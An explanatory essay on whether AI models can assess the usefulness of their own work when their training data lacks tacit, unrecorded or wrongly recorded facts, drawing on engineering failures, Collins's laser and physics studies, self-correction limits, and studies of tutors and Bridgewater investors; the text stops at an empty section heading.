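# Whether AI systems can judge the usefulness of their own work when their training data lacks critical context

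## What the question asks, and the kinds of fact a model can lack

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, computer code and plans. Its developers make it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts, a fragment at a time, the text of a huge collection of books, web pages, scientific papers and source code. Companies now give these models work that people used to do, including engineering, and somebody then has to decide which results to act on. A model that could sort the results itself would save a lot of trouble. One obstacle is that its training text lacks some of the facts that determine whether a piece of work is useful. Some of these facts were never written down, some stayed inside one company, and some were written down incorrectly. The question is whether a model that lacks such facts can still tell its useful work from its useless work.

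In a fictitious example, a water pump at a chemical plant fails, and an engineer asks a model to specify a replacement from the plant's drawings. The drawings show a pump that moves 40 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank whose inlet is 18 metres above it. The model adds 4 metres for friction in the pipe, for a total of 22. It multiplies density, gravity, flow and height, gets about 2.4 kilowatts of power into the water, and picks a pump and motor from a catalogue with a sensible margin. Every step is right, but eleven years ago the plant installed a taller tank, with its inlet 35 metres up, and a stronger pump to match, and nobody changed the drawings. Once installed, the replacement cannot push water as high as the inlet.

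### Correct work and useful work

The pump specification is correct in that it follows from the drawings and the physics, but it is useless. Work is useful if it serves its purpose for the people who will use it, under the conditions they actually face. Checking the arithmetic again would not reveal the problem, and neither would a second model with the same drawings. The specification's usefulness depends on the height of a tank. That height is critical context, meaning a fact that determines whether the work is useful but that the request does not state.

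Engineers call the two checks verification and validation. According to NASA's handbook for systems engineers, verification proves that "the product was done right", and validation proves that "the right product was done". Verification checks the product against each written requirement. Validation, as NASA defines it, concerns the product's intended purpose in its intended environment, which for this pump includes a 35-metre lift.

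In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote on software engineering, Shaw (2026) divides the gap further. She places a real need and the written requirement that stands in for it in the world, and a specification and the system built to it in the machine. Work can fail wherever one of these four does not match the next. The pump fails because the requirement does not match the need. Shaw also retells an old case in which the specification did not match the requirement. A computer controlled a chemical reactor under the rule "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The process engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought of settings inside the software, such as the position of the valve that let in catalyst. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, so the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

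Work can also be useful when it contains errors. A pump calculation that is five per cent out may serve well enough, and Shaw argues that engineers mostly want software that is good enough for its purpose and should spend on further correctness only where failure would cost more. So a model cannot conclude that its work is useless just because it judges that the work contains a mistake.

### Four kinds of missing fact

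Tacit knowledge is what people know and use but do not or cannot put into words. Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had just built a central control room that displayed data from the whole site. The room improved control less than expected. Experienced operators had been catching trouble early by walking around and noticing a new smell, a changed sound or a whiff of oil, which they could no longer do once they worked in the control room. Shaw distinguishes tacit knowledge from implicit context, which nobody states but a reader could in principle infer, such as the fact that an outdoor pump in northern Norway will be exposed to frost.

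The word "tacit" is often used more broadly than that. *PRAXIS* (2026), a paper on software agents that write code, applies it to undocumented agreements between the parts of a program, though a programmer could write down most of these in one line each. Such a fact is better called an unrecorded fact. Somebody could state it, but it appears in no text the model learned from, because it is local, private or was simply never written down.

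The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Uncontrolled Oleum Release* (2009) describes one at a plant in Petrolia, Pennsylvania. Some time before 1980, the plant set up a temporary emergency power supply for the pumps that moved oleum, a fuming form of sulfuric acid. The normal supply cut out automatically when a tank got dangerously full. The emergency supply did not, so a supervisor verbally told the operators to watch the tanks closely. Operators passed the practice on to newcomers for nearly 28 years, but it never entered the drawings or the written procedures. When the plant revised those procedures, the supervisor in charge asked an operator to remove what was out of date and add what was new. The emergency supply was neither, so the request didn't cover it. Two formal hazard reviews, in 2005 and 2008, also missed it, although each team included at least one experienced operator. AIChE's *Ensure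 Drawings and Procedures Are Accurate*, a bulletin for chemical engineers, notes that both reviews listed the automatic cut-out as a safeguard. In October 2008, an operator left for the day with a pump still running on the emergency supply, a tank overflowed, and about 2,500 people had to leave their homes or shelter indoors.

The drawing in the pump example belongs to another kind, the wrongly recorded fact, whose written version is false or out of date. Someone at the plant probably remembers the new tank, but nobody had spotted the error in the UK Supreme Court case *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables* (2017). The contract for two offshore wind farms told the contractor to follow an international design standard, and one value in that standard was wrong by a factor of about ten. Foundations designed to it looked much stronger than they were, and they began to fail shortly after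 the project was complete. Repairs cost €26.25 million. According to the High Court judgment in the same case, the designer was unaware of the error "like everyone else at the time". The Supreme Court still held the contractor liable for the repairs, because the contract also required a design that would last twenty years.

A selective record, one that leaves out some kinds of result, can also mislead even if every report in it is true. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, managers discussed damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they had compared only the flights on which heat had damaged a seal. Those flights showed no pattern across joint temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Including the undamaged flights shows that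 damage was more common at lower temperatures. There were three incidents of damage in twenty flights at 66 degrees or warmer, while all four flights at 63 degrees or colder had damage.

NASA had the records of the undamaged flights and could have put them back into the comparison. Someone who works from published material may have no record of the omitted cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers publish the experiments that worked and leave out failed attempts, because writing up a failure seems to take more effort than it is worth.

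Some real cases fit more than one category. The Petrolia drawing showed a single power supply, so an unrecorded fact had also made a recorded one false. The categories still matter because they call for different remedies. Asking an operator can reveal an unrecorded fact, but it may not help with a smell he has never tried to describe. Asking would not have corrected the wind-farm standard, because everyone had the same wrong number.

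### How a fact reaches a model

A model can get a fact from its training, the text of the request, or tools it uses while working.

A model learns about hydraulics, normal friction losses and pump catalogues from its training data, which includes only what somebody digitised and the developers could obtain. Shaw calls this material the digital shadow of reality and illustrates its limits with a puzzle. A solid block and a folding paper cup can both cast a square shadow from the front, a triangular one from the side and a round one from above, but only the cup holds water. Training also stops at a date. *TechRAG* (2026) lists what general models tend to lack in tyre and vehicle engineering: niche and proprietary knowledge, internal reports, and research published since training ended. Training data also mixes good practice with bad. Liu and colleagues observe that a coding assistant learns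 from both elegant solutions and clumsy workarounds.

The request can include private and recent facts that training cannot, but only if the person writing it knows them, recognises that they matter and types them out. The engineer with the broken pump did not mention the taller tank because he was relying on the drawings himself. The more expert the person, the more facts seem too obvious to mention. In *Against Vibes*, Bowman says that anyone judging a model's usefulness has to count the effort of describing the task, since a skilled programmer may be able to write a program with tight and unusual requirements faster than they can describe it.

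Tools are the most flexible of the three. Developers surround a model with software, often called scaffolding, that lets it search a document store, run a simulation, read a sensor, keep notes between sessions or send someone a question. But a tool can return only what its source contains. A search of the plant's files returns the same old drawing, possibly with an approval stamp that makes it look reliable. Chemical Processing's *Make Your Drawings Match Your Process* (2011) says that a safety review based on wrong diagrams may do more harm than good, and the same would apply to a model's review of its own pump specification. Sensors have the same limits as Shaw's control room. Liu and colleagues add that notes from earlier sessions usually don't show which parts someone checked and which the model guessed.

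A model may also not know when to look for a missing fact. In the pump example, the answer was on the nameplate of the failed pump, and a model able to ask for a photograph could have had it in minutes, but nothing in the drawings would prompt it to ask. *PRAXIS* makes the same point about code: when the missing knowledge is tacit, an agent's surroundings may contain no cue that it should investigate further.

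### Three abilities behind one question

The question of whether a model can judge its own work covers three abilities, and a model can have some without the others. A model's self-assessment is the verdict it gives on its own work, before, during or after doing it. The first ability is discrimination, which means rating good work above bad. The second is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success, so that 70% of the jobs it rates 70% likely to succeed do succeed. The third is the ability to obtain the fact it lacks.

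Suppose three models each specify parts for the same ten jobs, working from ten drawings. Only six of the drawings match the plant, so each model produces six useful parts and four useless ones.

| Model | Stated chance that the part is useful | Outcome | Average rating minus actual rate | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten jobs | 6 of 10 useful | 0 points | 0.50 |
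| B | 95% for six jobs, 85% for four | 6 of 6 useful, then 0 of 4 | 31 points too high | 1.00 |
| C | 80% for five jobs, 40% for five | 4 of 5 useful, then 2 of 5 | 0 points | 0.71 |

The discrimination score comes from pairing every useful part with every useless one, which here gives 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. A pair counts 1 if the useful part has the higher rating, a half if the two ratings tie and 0 otherwise, and the score is the average. Model C rates the useful part higher in 12 pairs, the same in 10 and lower in 2, so its score is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. Random ratings would score 0.50 on average. Statisticians call this score the area under the ROC curve.

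Model A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which parts to order. Model B sorts the jobs without error, but a manager who approves anything above 80% will order four useless parts. Model C is calibrated and sorts moderately well, as a model might if it used the fact that five of the drawings were recent and five were old.

The average gap in the table is only a rough test of calibration. A model that rated five jobs 100% and the other five 20%, with three useful parts in each group, would also average 60% but would be badly wrong about both groups. Papers also differ in how they use the term. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) separates calibration from the ability to rank, much as the table does, while *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ability to rank, so a claim that models are "well calibrated"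 can mean either.

A missing fact damages some of these abilities more than others. If nothing in the ten drawings hints at which four are out of date, no way of rating the jobs can reliably sort them better than chance. Model A can still arrive at its 60%, provided it has learned how often drawings like these are wrong. A model can therefore be well calibrated even when it lacks the information it needs to discriminate. A model whose ratings are poor on both counts might still do useful work if it always asked for a photograph of the nameplate before specifying a pump, or if it abstained, either by declining the job or by reporting that nobody could do it from the drawings alone.

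There are roughly three views on what follows for real models. The first is that missing facts prevent a model from judging its own work, because a model that has only the digital record of a job has nothing to compare its work with. The second is that models can learn much of what nobody wrote down, because experts' decisions carry traces of their judgment. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) argues that a model can recover tacit knowledge from those decisions and put it into words. People who hold the third view accept that the record has gaps and expect tools and feedback loops to fill them. In a feedback loop, someone or something tries the work, measures the result and uses the measurement to guide the next attempt.

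## The case that missing facts defeat self-assessment

The view that missing facts defeat self-assessment starts from a claim about people, which the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi made in *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and she may even ride perfectly well with a wrong theory of it. Polanyi thought this was because she attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small movements, and that she would wobble if she attended to the movements instead.

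He found the same thing in professional judgment. Textbooks list the symptoms of diseases, but a medical student cannot use the lists until she has practised at the bedside. British police kept a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. If experts cannot put what they know into words, a model that learns from their words seems bound to miss that knowledge.

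Polanyi accepted that such knowledge can be discovered, at least in part. He thought that motion studies could identify some of the cyclist's movements, though never all of them, and that a good pupil discovers for himself what the teacher could not tell him.

### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied scientists at work since the early 1970s, splits tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort, somatic knowledge lies in what a body can do, and collective knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a whole society. Riding a bicycle through traffic takes somatic knowledge to stay upright and collective knowledge to deal with other road users. Relational knowledge matters most for engineering work on paper, and it overlaps with what the previous section called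 unrecorded facts.

Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a powerful carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed people at all seven and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he interviewed had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

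Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing and never enough to let anyone else do it. But even the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them. The laser needed a very fast pulse of current, and a long wire slows such a pulse because of its inductance, its resistance to a change in current. In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins said that someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. Even without knowing about inductance, someone who had seen a working laser would copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode.

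Builders also worried about things that didn't matter. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossible, and Collins estimated that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by working with its neighbours. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

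The study only partly supports the pessimistic view. Collins called the field unusually suitable for his thesis because it was new and experimental, and he allowed that somebody might reinvent the laser without reading anything. More important for self-assessment, the people who lacked the knowledge to build a working laser, and sometimes to explain why theirs failed, could still tell that it had failed by switching it on, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. Someone with only the circuit diagram and a sketch of the bench could not have run that test.

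### How physicists dismissed a well-written paper

Scientists at the edge of a field often have no simple test of whether something works. When Collins began studying gravitational wave detectors, he couldn't tell which ones worked, because physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. In such fields, experts have to decide by other means which claims deserve their time.

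Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, use an earlier study by Collins to show what those means are. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper argued that the standard detectors, in which laser beams travel through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One recipient praised its clear figures and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper. The physicists still decided not to study it further.

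Collins and Thorne give eight reasons. The first, which comes from Collins's own understanding of how scientists work, is that the physicists' training had directed their attention to some ideas and journals and away from others. The physicists reported the other seven. The style seemed off. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never seen this article or one like it by him. He had little record of scientific accomplishment. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited each other. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a kind of paper that physicists had stopped taking seriously long ago.

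According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to judge in this way through years of apprenticeship and talk within small groups of specialists. A language model learns from text and takes no part in these conversations, so it lacks the physicists' grounds for ignoring the paper. If it judged the paper by its clear figures and well-explained equations, it would be relying on features that did not matter.

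Several of the eight reasons are less tacit than this suggests. A model with a search tool could use databases to look up an author's publications, a journal's standing and a pattern of mutual citation. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, and they note that their own paper might fail the test because its reference list includes sixteen works by Collins. They add that a purely statistical filter would throw out every radical idea, good or bad, whereas physicists leave some room for exceptions. One of the recipients mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. That is a fair worry about statistics, but rejecting a paper because one has "never heard of the author" carries the same risk.

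Collins and Thorne do not report giving the paper to a model, so this part of their case is an argument about how models learn, not a measurement. The study shows how the physicists decided, but not whether they were right. The argument also has a limited range, because Collins and Thorne expect models to answer soundly where experts have written down a consensus, and every model they asked rejected the claim that vaccines cause autism. They also think machines could contribute to sciences such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so firmly on methods that progress means solving well-defined puzzles. Much routine engineering relies on settled science of this sort but can lack a local fact, such as the height of a tank.

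### The Monty Hall tests

Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle based on the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the other two. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times in three. In 2023, Colin Fraser, a writer on chatbots, changed the puzzle by making the doors glass. ChatGPT still recommended the swap, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne suspect this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had corrected the answer by hand.

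In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried a new variant in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models advised the contestant to swap, and the few that mentioned the apocalypse treated it as irrelevant. Collins and Thorne also put the question to people, after explaining the original puzzle to them. They received 14 replies and set aside four, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the original solution. The ten remaining respondents all considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car without petrol. Most of them worked out that the contestant should keep the first box, which holds a goat two times in three. One wanted to switch to the box the host had just opened, since it certainly held a goat.

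The contrast is striking, but it comes from one prompt and ten people, and the two people who answered without reasons may not have thought of the goat either. The prompt also tests whether models use what they know, rather than how they cope with a missing fact. There is plenty in books and websites about the value of a goat when the shops are empty, and any of these models could presumably have explained it if asked. They did not use that knowledge because the prompt resembled a famous puzzle with a famous answer. Collins and Thorne call this effect "overshadowing". In one of their examples, a cat was already dead when it went into the box, but GPT-4o still gave it a 50% chance of being alive, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. Failures like these are a reason to distrust a model's judgment even when nothing is missing, but better training could fix them, whereas it could not fix ignorance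 of the tank.

Collins and Thorne concede that models will probably handle the apocalypse puzzle within "a year or two", and the models they tested are already well over a year old. They deny that this would show better reasoning, since by then people will have published the answer. But one of their own results is hard to explain that way. After ChatGPT could solve the version with glass doors, Collins invented one with opaque doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne call its success a puzzle. A fairer test would give old and new models a set of unpublished variants and see whether the new models did better.

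### Learning that stops when training ends

Collins and Thorne focus mostly on what people leave out of their writing. Two other writers start from what happens to a model after training, and their argument would hold even if the model had learned a great deal of tacit knowledge during training.

Journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026) that models have tacit knowledge of their own. He pasted nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written into ChatGPT, which named him as the author but, when asked for its reasons, could not point to any phrase or habit that gave him away. So a system trained on text can learn more than the text states outright. Lee objects that models pick up such knowledge during training and almost never afterwards. Developers freeze a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, before they release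 it. A human scientist forms new hunches throughout an experiment, but a model running the same experiment can store them only in a limited working memory.

For longer jobs, developers let a model write notes and files, clear its working memory and carry on from what it wrote. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week. Each one arrives with good general training, reads earlier workers' notes and spends the last hours of the week writing notes for the next. This might work for a receptionist, but it would not have worked for Lee as an intern at Google in 2010, when he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. Each handover also loses any knowledge that a worker can't put into words, because it can't go into the notes.

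Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had made a similar argument the year before in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), using a music lesson instead of the office. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

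Patel's observations from his own work bear more directly on self-assessment. When he wrote essays with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but they improved after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. The model had learned something of what he wanted, but lost it when the session ended. He also used Claude Code, a programming assistant that shortens its record of a long session into a summary. After a summary, it would often undo an improvement that had taken hard work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. That reason had emerged during the work, and without it the model misjudged the odd-looking code.

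These are one user's observations of models from early 2025, and Lee calls his central claim a strong hunch. He also admits that the office comparison is unfair to models in one respect, since a model can read a 100,000-word document in seconds and go through hundreds of handovers in the time a person takes for one. How much good notes can preserve needs to be measured. Neither writer thinks the limit is permanent, and Patel gave even odds that AI will learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

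### The shared-gap argument

None of this yet shows that a model cannot judge its own work. A model that lacked a fact when it made a design might still notice on review that the design is doubtful, though there is a short argument against this possibility.

1. The judge learned from the same records as the maker. In self-assessment, they are the same model.
2. A fact that determines whether the design is useful appears neither in those records nor in the request.
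3. The judge's verdict can depend only on the design, the request and what the judge has learned. If two designs look alike in all of these respects, the judge will treat them alike, even if one will work and the other will fail because of the missing fact.
4. The judge's approval therefore says nothing about the missing fact.
5. A second review draws on the same information, so it adds nothing either.

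Suppose a model produces 100 designs. Fifty are useful, 20 have faults that a careful reader could find from the record, and 30 will fail for an unrecorded reason. A judge that is as good as possible without the missing facts will reject the 20 with visible faults and approve the other 80. Of those 80, 50 are useful, so the review raises the useful share from 50% to 62.5%. A second review won't raise it further, because the judge still lacks the facts it needs to identify the 30 that will fail.

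The judge gets 0.70 on the discrimination score from the previous section, because it ranks 1,000 of the 2,500 pairs correctly and ties on the other 1,500. Among the 80 designs it approves, its score is 0.50, the same as guessing.

Repeated approval can also mislead people who rely on it. The judge approves every useful design and 30 of the 50 useless ones, so a useful design is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as likely to be approved as a useless one. Before review, the odds that a design is useful are 1 to 1. One approval correctly raises them to 1.67 to 1, a probability of 62.5%. A manager who treated each further approval as new evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.67 each time.

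| Approvals in a row | What the manager believes | Share actually useful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 62.5% |

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a theoretical preprint that has not gone through peer review, proves a general version. Let G be the work, T whether it is correct, Z the blind spots that maker and judge share, and A₁ to Aₖ the judge's verdicts in k reviews. The proof assumes that, for anyone who already knows G and Z, the judge's scores carry no further information about T. It follows that

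I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G),

where I(T; X | G) is the information that X gives about T to someone who already has the work. The limit on the right does not grow with the number of reviews. The preprint also works out how little one approval is worth when the judge is lenient. If a judge accepts 99% of incorrect work, its approval carries at most about 0.014 bits of evidence, where one bit would double the odds. In the example of the 100 designs, the first approval carries 0.74 bits and each later one carries none.

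A common remedy is to have the model review its work in a fresh session, without the reasoning that led to it. According to the preprint, this can remove errors that the judge would otherwise inherit from that reasoning, but it cannot supply facts missing from the weights. In the example, a careless first review might catch only 10 of the 20 visible faults and approve 90 designs, 55.6% of them useful. A fresh review that caught the other 10 would raise the share to 62.5%, and more careful review could not raise it further. A model from another company might reason differently and so catch more of the visible faults, but it would still not know about a tank that appears in nobody's training data.

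### What the argument leaves standing

Under this argument, missing facts limit the judge's discrimination but not its calibration. Like Model A in the previous section, the judge could give all 80 designs the same rating, here 62.5%, and be perfectly calibrated, because 50 of them are useful. Suppose that a useful design earns £10,000 and a failed one costs £20,000. Building all 80 would earn £500,000 and lose £600,000, so a manager could tell from the rating that he shouldn't build the whole batch. He could also work out how much to pay for testing. If a trial could show which 50 designs work, he could build only those and earn £500,000, so he should be willing to pay up to £6,250 per design for the trial.

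But the judge would have to learn that rate, and a selective record gives the wrong one. A model that had read mainly about successful projects might estimate 90%. Researchers mostly find that models are overconfident, so no one should assume that a model would give the correct figure of 62.5%.

The argument also applies to people. A human consultant who had only the plant's drawings would approve the wrong pump too. Collins (2014), in *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, compares what experts and non-experts have to go on when they assess a maverick claim, and being human does not help the non-experts. Collins and Thorne say that even some scientists fail to recognise fringe journals outside their own specialty. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and he thinks he still lacks part of the basis for their judgments because he never served an apprenticeship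 in physics. The steps above show that outsiders cannot judge work that depends on inside knowledge. Lee and Patel add that a human outsider who joins the plant becomes an insider within months, while a model with frozen weights starts each job as an outsider again.

The argument depends most on its third step, which assumes that designs that will fail look just like designs that will work. Often they look different. Suppose that 24 of the 30 hidden failures came from drawings more than ten years old, but only 10 of the 50 useful designs did. A judge that had learned to reject old drawings would approve 40 useful designs and 6 useless ones, so 87% of its approvals would be correct. It still couldn't identify what was wrong with any particular drawing. Collins and Thorne allow for something similar when they say that the statistics of published physics might lead a model to "stumble on" criteria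 like those of the physicists. How well a model can judge by such inference depends on how many traces the missing facts have left.

The argument also depends on the judge being unable to get the missing fact. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* states that its limits no longer apply once the judge can run a test or consult a source that the maker did not have. The British laser builders overcame a gap in knowledge they all shared by visiting a laboratory with a working laser. A photograph of that laser would have shown the metal frame and the short wire, even if nobody in the room knew why they mattered. Collins suspected, however, that an unwritten etiquette allowed visitors to remember what they saw but not to photograph it.

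## The case that models can learn what nobody wrote down

A visitor who copied the metal frame of a working TEA laser got a short wire to the electrode without knowing that he needed one. The builders' skill had left a trace in the laser, and the view that models can learn unwritten knowledge depends on traces like this. Even when an expert cannot explain her choices, they show in her designs, corrections and prose. A model that sees enough of her work could learn what guided it.

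Apprentices already learn things that nobody wrote down. The economist Enrique Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, quotes Polanyi on the apprentice who watches a master and picks up the rules of an art, "including those which are not explicitly known to the master himself". Ide writes that AI systems, unlike earlier machines and software, can also learn from examples. In conference slides for *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) distinguish ordinary business software, which automates mental work that people can reduce to rules, from AI, which automates mental work that they cannot. La Nación's article *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana* reports Ide's view that AI finds patterns in data that people are unable to describe. Its example is a brand's old advertisements, which reflect years of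 judgment about what suits the brand.

Ide's paper also suggests a limit. In his mathematical model of human trainees, outsiders can see how productive an expert is, but they can learn her methods only by working beside her. If the same is true of AI systems, finished work will often not be enough for them to learn from, and they will need some record of how the expert did the work.

### How a model can recognise what it cannot explain

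ChatGPT identified Timothy B. Lee as the writer of an unpublished essay but could not explain how it had recognized him. It was probably combining many weak clues. During training, a model predicts text better if it responds to the writer's style, so it becomes sensitive to style even though nobody has listed any writer's habits for it. Some models can also predict the results of research they have never read, possibly through the same process.

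Suppose the essay shows twenty small habits, such as a liking for short openings, and each is 1.5 times as common in Lee's writing as in other journalists'. If the habits are independent, they multiply the odds that he wrote it by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Starting from one candidate in a thousand, the odds become 3.3 to 1 in his favour, a probability of 77%. The identification doesn't depend on any single habit, since removing one still leaves odds of 2.2 to 1. When Lee asked for reasons, ChatGPT had to write new text, which did not necessarily describe the calculation that had produced his name.

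In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) use Polanyi's phrase to say that machines now "know more than they can tell". They add that a company can copy this knowledge from one model to another without anyone putting it into words, whereas a human master has to train each apprentice.

It is less clear whether people or models can turn such knowledge into written advice. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that no number of if-then rules can capture tacit knowledge, because its variables continuously affect one another. A table of the twenty habits above would fail if the meaning of each habit depended on all the others. Researchers at the University of Minnesota, by contrast, claim that a model can study experts' behaviour and write down the knowledge behind it.

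### What a model learned from maths tutors

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* uses 700 real exchanges between maths tutors and children in first to fifth grade. Each exchange ends with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Earlier researchers had asked expert tutors how they would have replied instead. The researchers had also interviewed four experts and turned their accounts into three steps: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it.

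The Minnesota team gave GPT-4o 320 of these exchanges, with both the novice and the expert replies, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model whose training data ended in September 2023. The guidance it wrote typically had about eight steps, one of which was to acknowledge the child's effort before correcting the mistake. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote guidance without seeing any exchanges, and guidance based on the exchanges but limited to three steps.

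The team then tested each kind of guidance on GPT-4o and on 456 people who had never tutored maths. GPT-4o used each kind to reply to 122 new mistakes. The people each read one kind of guidance or none, then replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded. A reply counted as useful if it helped the child find the mistake without giving away the answer.

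| Guidance | GPT-4o's replies: points above no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account, from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, without exchanges | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from exchanges | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o's, from exchanges, three steps only | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The guidance that GPT-4o drew freely from the exchanges beat the experts' own account in both tests, but mostly because it produced kinder replies. In the first test, it led by 0.45 points for caring and by 0.17 for usefulness, though the second lead was not statistically significant. The novices' replies showed no significant difference in usefulness either. About 60% of replies from novices with this guidance opened with a phrase such as "Good try", compared with about 40% from novices whose guidance GPT-4o had written without the exchanges.

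The knowledge may not have been very hidden, either. The team also tried general tips from two university websites on correcting students, and the overall scores did not differ significantly from those for the extracted guidance. But the extracted guidance scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher for usefulness than the two sets of tips, which suggests that it contained something specific to maths.

The team repeated the first test with two Anthropic models from autumn 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see whether the results held for another company's models. Guidance from the exchanges again beat the experts' account, but it was not significantly better than the guidance these models wrote without seeing any exchanges. The models may have already learned from their training text what they could have learned from the exchanges. That would support the idea that traces of tacit knowledge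 are common in text, but it would weaken the claim that the models learned from these particular experts. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, wrote guidance that did worse than the experts' account.

In the first test, GPT-4o was grading its own replies, so the study is also evidence about self-assessment. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, some of them written by people. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the tutors' at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 means identical rankings. The tutors agreed with one another about equally well on both, so disagreement among them doesn't explain why GPT-4o did worse on usefulness. The tutors were also predicting whether a reply would help, because no child ever saw the new replies.

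### What investors find worth reading

*Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, a June 2026 paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, is the clearest attempt to measure how much experts leave out of their instructions. It describes six small jobs that the firm's investors do every day. Three involve judging relevance, such as whether a news story matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going. The other three involve separating fresh analysis from boilerplate. Investors find these jobs trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they counted a story about President Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about share prices falling after he threatened China with tariffs as relevant, though both mix politics and finance.

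Bridgewater counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the investors' answer. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% when given only a plain statement of each task. The experts then wrote fuller instructions. They also split "relevant" into "interesting" and "uninteresting", because a small company's stock market listing is financial news but rarely matters to an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best general model reached 78.2%. Software that searched for better prompts did not raise accuracy further.

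Bridgewater then trained an open model, Qwen3-235B, which had initially scored 44.8%. The model answered examples and received a reward when its answer matched the recorded one, so the investors did not have to explain anything. After training, it scored 84.7% on examples it had not seen and made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model.

The comparison of 50% with 85% makes the tacit part look larger than it was. Roughly 25 of those 35 points came from instructions that the experts managed to write once asked. O'Connor writes in the Financial Times column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* that better prompts "didn't work either", but by Bridgewater's own figures they produced most of the gain. Most of what the general models lacked was knowledge that the experts could state but hadn't written down. The remaining gain, 6.5 points over the best general model,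 is the best estimate here of what the experts' decisions conveyed beyond their instructions. This estimate is rough, because the comparison also involves a different model, and a standard training method got Qwen to only 73.5%, below the best general model with good instructions.

The source of the training answers mattered too. Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose workers were not investment experts, and models trained on those labels performed poorly because the labels were often wrong. The company then trained a model on the purchased labels and sent its own experts only the examples where the model's answer still differed from the label. This saved the experts' time, though it would miss any wrong label that the model had learned to reproduce.

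The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the figures come from an internal evaluation. They also measure agreement with Bridgewater's investors, not whether the chosen documents led to better investments.

### A movement that bricklayers did not mention

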